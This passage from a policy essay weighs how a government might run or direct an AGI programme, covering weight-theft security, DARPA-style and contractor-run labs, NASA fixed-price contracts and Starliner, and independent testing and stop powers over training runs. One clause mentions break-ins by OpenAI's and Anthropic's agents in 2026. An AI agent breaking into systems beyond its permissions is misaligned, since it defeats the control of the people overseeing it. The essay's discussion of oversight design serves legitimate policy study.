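Security is a stronger argument for state control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and cut a network off from the internet. Its intelligence agencies may also learn of a theft before it happens.

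Some protection against the theft of model weights is simple engineering, such as hardware that limits how much data can leave the site each day. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in under two days over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would stretch that to 200 days, giving guards far more time to notice. It would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

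American agencies have suffered this kind of theft repeatedly. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of secret documents from the NSA in 2013. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, an employee of the CIA's hacking unit, copied many of its tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing the following year. According to the CIA's internal review, staff had shared administrator passwords, the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them, and the agency might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had obtained the tools and kept them secret. Like an AGI programme, the unit employed gifted programmers to build secret software under pressure to produce results.

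In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, in the worst known breach of personnel records. The year before, it had expelled one intruder but missed another, who had used a contractor's login. Its inspector general had warned about weak security for years. The office's network was not classified, so the breach is weak evidence of how secure a sealed laboratory would be. But the theft made later breaches easier, because the files recorded people's debts, foreign contacts and past drug use, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to find someone in an AGI programme to bribe or blackmail.

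Insiders steal from companies too. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. We can't tell from the public record whether government or industry is safer, because the most successful thefts stay secret. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk in both. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 26% with 300 people and 95% with 3,000.

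A classified site would therefore probably protect weights better than an ordinary company does, if officials gave few people access. But secrecy would make safety decisions harder to check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter brings executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of concerns such as privacy and civil rights. An engineer at a secret laboratory might go to prison for giving the kind of public testimony that a Thiokol engineer gave after the Challenger disaster.

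### Slowness as a safety measure

A slow state programme might leave more time for safety research, but Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that bureaucracy would make the safety work less competent too. For example, suppose a programme needs three years to build AGI and its safety researchers need four years to learn how to control it, so AGI arrives a year too early. If bureaucracy halves everyone's speed, the two jobs take six and eight years, and AGI arrives two years too early. If the safety researchers work outside the bureaucracy at their original speed, they finish two years before AGI arrives. But they would need access to the latest models, which a secret programme might not give them.

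A slower programme could still help people outside it by giving legislators more time to write laws and software companies more time to fix the weaknesses that AI models can exploit. These benefits depend on no rival building AGI first. A less careful competitor that needed five years would finish after the three-year programme but before the six-year one.

A deliberate pause avoids Davidson's objection if the programme stops training larger models and lets its safety researchers keep using the chips. But officials would have to use ambiguous test results to identify the right moment to pause. Late deliveries and slow hiring would hold up the safety researchers as well.

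## Organisational forms that change who decides

A government department doesn't have to choose a method, run the machines and decide when to stop all by itself. The government can pay a university to run a laboratory, give temporary managers money for risky research, set up a public corporation or have private companies compete to meet goals it sets.

| Form | Who chooses the method | Who employs the experts | Who bears the loss | Who can dismiss whom | What often goes wrong |
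|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The laboratory, within a programme that officials approve | A university or company | The government, apart from the contractor's fee | Officials can replace the contractor, which can replace the director | Officials add controls after every mistake |
| DARPA-style agency | A manager on a short term | Mostly the universities and companies it funds | The government | The manager can end a project, and the agency's head can end a programme | Nobody takes up the results |
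| Public corporation | Its own managers | The corporation | The corporation, then taxpayers | A politically appointed board can dismiss the chief executive | Politicians interfere |
| Private developers under state direction | Each company | The companies | The companies, if the price is fixed | Officials can drop a company, and its board can replace its managers | One supplier becomes indispensable |

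### Laboratories that contractors run

Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the Army. In principle, the department decides what it wants and pays for it, and the contractor decides how to do the work. A laboratory director can raise a scientist's salary or move people off a failing project without going through civil service procedures. The department still approves the laboratory's general pay plan, so no director could match OpenAI's pay.

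Over the years, the department has taken back much of the control over how the work is done. In 2015, a commission set up by Congress counted more than 50 earlier reviews of the laboratories over four decades. The commission and many of those reviews complained that officials kept adding inspections and approvals until they were managing the work themselves. A panel led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, had made much the same complaint in 1995.

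Officials have an understandable reason to add controls after an accident. People would blame them if they left the rules alone and it happened again, but nobody blames them when extra paperwork delays an experiment. In February 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store because workers had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one. The store closed for nearly three years. The department cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90%, to some $6 million, but taxpayers paid for the clean-up, which cost far more.

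The same caution slows computer purchases. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, discussed a planned Energy Department AI programme that preceded the Genesis Mission. He urged the department to avoid the long reviews that come before each large purchase, although he accepted that buying faster would get less performance for the money. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) thought the department uniquely well placed to lead the same programme because of its laboratories and supercomputing experience. That experience is a good reason to let a laboratory run an AGI programme's machines, but it doesn't mean the department can buy them quickly.

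### Managers who can start and stop projects

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no laboratories. It employs about 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a programme, gets the director's approval, chooses teams at universities and companies, and can stop paying a team that misses its targets. Managers who will soon leave have little reason to protect an old project, but when they go, they take much of what they have learned. The method suits a search for one outstanding idea.

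Copies of DARPA have had mixed results. In two cases, politicians set up the agency without first giving its managers the freedom that makes the model work. In 2002 Congress created a version for the Department of Homeland Security and authorised a $500 million fund, but the department never gave the agency an independent budget of that size. Germany founded its agency, SPRIND, in 2019 and left it under ordinary financial rules until a law at the end of 2023 freed it from many of them.

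ARPA-E, the American version for energy, has had more freedom and has been studied more. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers tended to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A committee that averages scores would have rejected many of these. In 2020, Goldstein and other colleagues found that start-ups with early ARPA-E awards patented more than other clean-energy start-ups, but had no clear advantage in raising money or finding a buyer. The Pentagon can buy what DARPA develops, while ARPA-E's companies have to sell to the energy industry. An AGI programme would be closer to DARPA, because it could use successful methods itself.

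Nobody has tried the DARPA model on a project that needs most of a country's AI chips. A DARPA manager who ends a $20 million project disappoints one team and can fund another. But the head of government would decide whether to end a training run that occupies the national cluster, even if the manager's contract gave them that power.

### A publicly owned developer

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal argued that the government should own and run part of the AI industry. It would build data centres, train models on its own cloud, organise public data and hire many more specialists. Private companies would continue alongside it, under rules like those for public utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" who would also improve contracting, because they could better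 judge private suppliers.

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, rejected most of this. He had worked for a government contractor before moving to the AI infrastructure business, so he knew both sides but was also defending his own industry. In his notes on the paper, he called the idea of affordable AI staff absurd. The British institute has a hundred or so researchers, which suggests that he overstated this, at least for a small body that tests models. His objection is more convincing for a developer that competes with the companies for thousands of people.

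He also asked what would happen to the machines when Congress failed to pass a budget. During one such lapse, he was paid only because his employer, a contractor, covered his salary. If a cluster like GPT-4.5's had sat idle for the whole 43-day shutdown of 2025, the lost computing would have been worth between $60 million and $310 million.

A public corporation with its own income could avoid this. The Tennessee Valley Authority funds itself by selling electricity and can pay its managers far more than a federal department can. But it still faces political pressure. In August 2020 President Trump dismissed its chairman over a plan to replace some of its IT staff with contractors, and complained about the chief executive's pay. The authority dropped the plan within days. An AI corporation would also need something to sell. If it sold access to its models, it would face much of the commercial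 pressure that public ownership was supposed to remove.

Lockwood doubted that public supercomputers were reliable enough for large training runs, and said he would love to see a leading government machine train a trillion-parameter model to completion. The Swiss public team behind Apertus has since completed a large run, but its model was only a fourteenth of that size.

Events have weakened two of his other objections. Sitaraman and Pascal had warned that a contractor might withhold an important product over a disagreement with the government, and he asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic came close when it refused to permit two military uses of Claude, although it kept offering the model for everything else. He also denied that the companies were reckless and considered them at least as security-conscious as classified sites. That view is harder to defend after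 the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026.

### Private developers under state direction

Some proposals let companies build AGI and give the state the power to set limits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The companies would choose their own methods and hire their own staff, and shareholders would bear the losses. The host government could vet staff, block a release or halt development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies.

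This arrangement needs fewer expert officials than a state laboratory because the government doesn't direct research. But officials would still have to know when to order a halt, and Bostrom's paper doesn't cover the details of regulation. Wide ownership could also make a halt harder. Bostrom wants powerful investors to have a personal reason to defend the company against confiscation, but they would also have reason to oppose a costly pause.

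He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With one, the government might help it buy its rivals and restrict their chips, and officials would have no other company to compare it with. With several, he points out, a company that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another.

Other versions give the state a larger part in setting goals. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye wanted officials to define a target and set the tests for it. The target was an AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. He was certain that good coordination would achieve this within a year, but gave no evidence. The tests would also be harder to write than those for a vaccine, because nobody would know how fast a company's research would have gone without the AI. Belfield (2024),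 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow according to the results and absorb the remaining projects only later, so officials would have some evidence of their own competence before all the projects depended on it.

### What NASA bought at a fixed price

The best-documented test of state-directed competition comes from spaceflight. In 2006 NASA offered companies about $500 million to develop ways of carrying cargo to the International Space Station. It paid fixed sums for milestones, such as a completed design or a test flight. The companies kept their rockets and could sell flights to other customers. NASA ended its agreement with one of the first two winners, Rocketplane Kistler, after the company failed to raise enough private money. By then NASA had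 paid the company less than a fifth of the promised sum, and it gave the remaining work to another company.

Zapata, a NASA cost analyst, reports in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that SpaceX put $454 million of its own money into the work and received $396 million from NASA. He estimated that each kilogram SpaceX delivered up to mid-2017 cost NASA about $89,000, compared with about $135,000 for Orbital ATK, the other supplier, and about $272,000 for the Space Shuttle. His figures for the two companies include the cost of their failed launches.

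NASA also estimated what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost if the agency had developed it by its usual method. The first estimate was almost $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $390 million, including work on an earlier rocket. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) shows why the tenfold saving people sometimes cite from these figures is too high. After visiting SpaceX, NASA staff corrected the technical details and ran the calculation again.

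| Estimate, in 2010 dollars | NASA's usual method | Commercial method |
|---|---|---|
| First details, one rocket | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Corrected details, two test rockets | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| Corrected, leaving out fee, support and contingency | $900 million | $443 million |

The corrected figures differ by a factor of about three. But the fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems, and removing these from the cost-plus estimate too lowers the factor to two. Even that factor depends on NASA's assumptions. The analysts assumed stable requirements, lean management and an efficient team for the fixed-price project and the opposite for the cost-plus one, so the calculation could hardly have favoured cost-plus. SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

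NASA developed the Space Launch System (SLS), its rocket for returning astronauts to the Moon, mostly on cost-plus contracts. It had spent $23.8 billion on the rocket since 2012, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. Officials projected that each of the first four launches with the Orion crew capsule would cost at least $4.2 billion, not counting $42 billion of earlier development, Columbia Gorge News reported. The contract for a second launch tower grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion before NASA ordered the contractor to stop work in February 2026, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. NASA now plans to cancel or repurpose four systems, including the tower, with contracts worth a total of $5.9 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination*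 (2026).

The form of contract is only part of the reason for the difference. SLS lifts several times as much as Falcon 9, and Congress told NASA to reuse Shuttle parts and contractors where practical, which protected jobs but limited the engineers' choices. SpaceX could design its rocket for low cost and had other customers to share the expense.

Fixed prices don't guarantee punctual or cheap work. By 2024, companies contracted to deliver equipment to the Moon had run at least 14 months late on average, and costs had risen by $208 million, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes research which found that what NASA pays launch companies rises by about 4% a year. The agency may save money when it first opens a market, then lose some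 of those savings if few sellers remain.

### Where the method failed: Boeing's Starliner

In 2014 NASA again used fixed-price contracts, this time to carry astronauts, awarding $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX's capsule qualified in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Boeing's Starliner first carried a crew in June 2024. Thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the astronauts temporarily lost full control of the capsule. They docked safely, but NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts waited more than eight months for a flight home with SpaceX.

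The contract worked as intended on cost, since Boeing has absorbed most of an overrun of more than $2 billion. But it didn't give NASA the knowledge it needed to judge whether the capsule was safe. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the agency's "limited-touch" management for this, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Isaacman had flown twice with SpaceX, so he was not a neutral judge of Boeing. However, SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reports that the investigators, who finished their report before he took office, also found that a hands-off contract had limited what NASA could see of the development.

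NASA OIG found that officials had trusted Boeing's long experience and accepted unrealistic schedules. They had a contractual right to see some data from Boeing's flight simulator but never used that right, so they didn't fully analyse the failures there. In an AGI programme, a government could similarly negotiate access to a developer's training logs but employ nobody with the time or skill to read them.

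Because NASA wanted two suppliers, astronauts could keep flying with SpaceX when Boeing failed. But NASA admitted that wanting two suppliers had also influenced engineering decisions during and after Boeing's Starliner mission. Officials who want to keep a second AI developer in business might likewise excuse a weak safety result.

Boeing did not bear every later cost. NASA has added $359 million for repairs and for adapting Starliner to a new rocket, and the next crew won't fly before mid-2028, according to CNN reporting relayed in 24tv.ua's *Starliner получает еще один шанс*. As of late September, NASA planned an uncrewed test for December or January, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026).

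### Dividing one AGI programme between them

Suppose a government wanted one AGI programme and could use whichever form suited each decision.

| Decision | Who would make it | What would still need expert officials |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Three competing companies, and a DARPA-style office for methods they neglect | Choosing which company gets the largest run |
| Compute purchase | A contractor-operated laboratory, at fixed prices | Approving the workload and the acceptance tests |
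| Operation | The same laboratory | Inspecting its records |
| Testing | A government institute outside the programme | Almost all of it |
| Stopping | The laboratory's shift staff or the institute | Deciding whether to restart |

The companies would share the laboratory's cluster, so whoever allocated time on it would in effect set the research direction. Officials could postpone choosing a direction by giving each company an equal share of the time for smaller runs. Milestone payments could depend on evidence, such as a forecast of prediction error that a later run confirmed, but not on discoveries.

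Eventually only one company could have the whole cluster. If the quality of the companies' methods follows a bell curve, the best of three is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above average. Officials whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality would, on average, pick a company only 0.42 above. This would lose half the benefit of competition when the most money was at stake, so the choice needs people who have worked on large runs. The DARPA-style office could spend perhaps 5% of the budget on methods that all three companies ignored, and a bad choice there would cost little.

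The laboratory would buy the cluster at a fixed price and hire the engineers to run it. The government could supply the land, as the Department of Energy did in July 2025 when it offered private builders four of its sites (Lockwood, *government's role in AI*). Officials would need to resist adding another approval step each time a delivery failed.

The testing institute should have its own budget and staff, because it would have to reject models that the rest of the programme had spent years building. It would also need the right to see logs and saved copies of the model during a training run, and enough researchers to use that right. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft is an example of the problems that can follow when an overseer has such access but doesn't use it.

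The laboratory's shift staff and the institute could each stop a run immediately. If each missed 20% of real dangers and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly stopped 5% of safe runs, together they would wrongly stop about 10%.

To restart, the company would have to explain what had happened, and the institute would have to accept the explanation. An elected leader might still want to overrule the institute because a rival country was ahead. The law could allow that but require a signed order giving reasons, which a committee of legislators would see within a day. Belfield suggests extending the same control to developers outside the programme by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips for a frontier run.

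### Who answers for it, and who gains power

When several bodies share the decisions, each can blame another. An AGI programme would need one named person in charge of making the parts work together, and HealthCare.gov had no such person. Special bodies can also escape ordinary scrutiny. Britain exempted ARIA, its version of DARPA, from the freedom of information law. The exemption spares a small staff some work but makes ARIA's choices harder to examine.

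The government could become dependent on the winning company. NASA has only one American spacecraft that can take crews to the International Space Station, SpaceX's capsule. 24tv.ua reports that NASA has agreed to pay SpaceX $946 million for three more missions while the company plans to wind the capsule down. An AGI programme could reduce this risk by owning the code and weights it paid for, and by having the laboratory's engineers practise running them without the company. The company would charge more for such terms, and might refuse them if it had better customers.

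Public ownership would not necessarily spread power more widely. Bostrom estimates the inequality of global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. An American national project would score 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 96% of the world's people would have none. But these figures measure ownership, and a person may be able to control an AGI without owning much of it. In Bostrom's illustration of the share structure, some founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each. He also notes that Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project when he was vice president, so a government can keep such a project secret from its own senior officials.

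The divided programme has the same weakness if one person can dismiss everyone in it. A president who could remove the head of the testing institute, cancel the laboratory's contract and cut off a company's chips would face no real check from these organisations. Congress could give the institute's head a fixed term and require congressional consent for dismissal. That would protect a careful head from an impatient president, but it would also make an incompetent head hard to remove.
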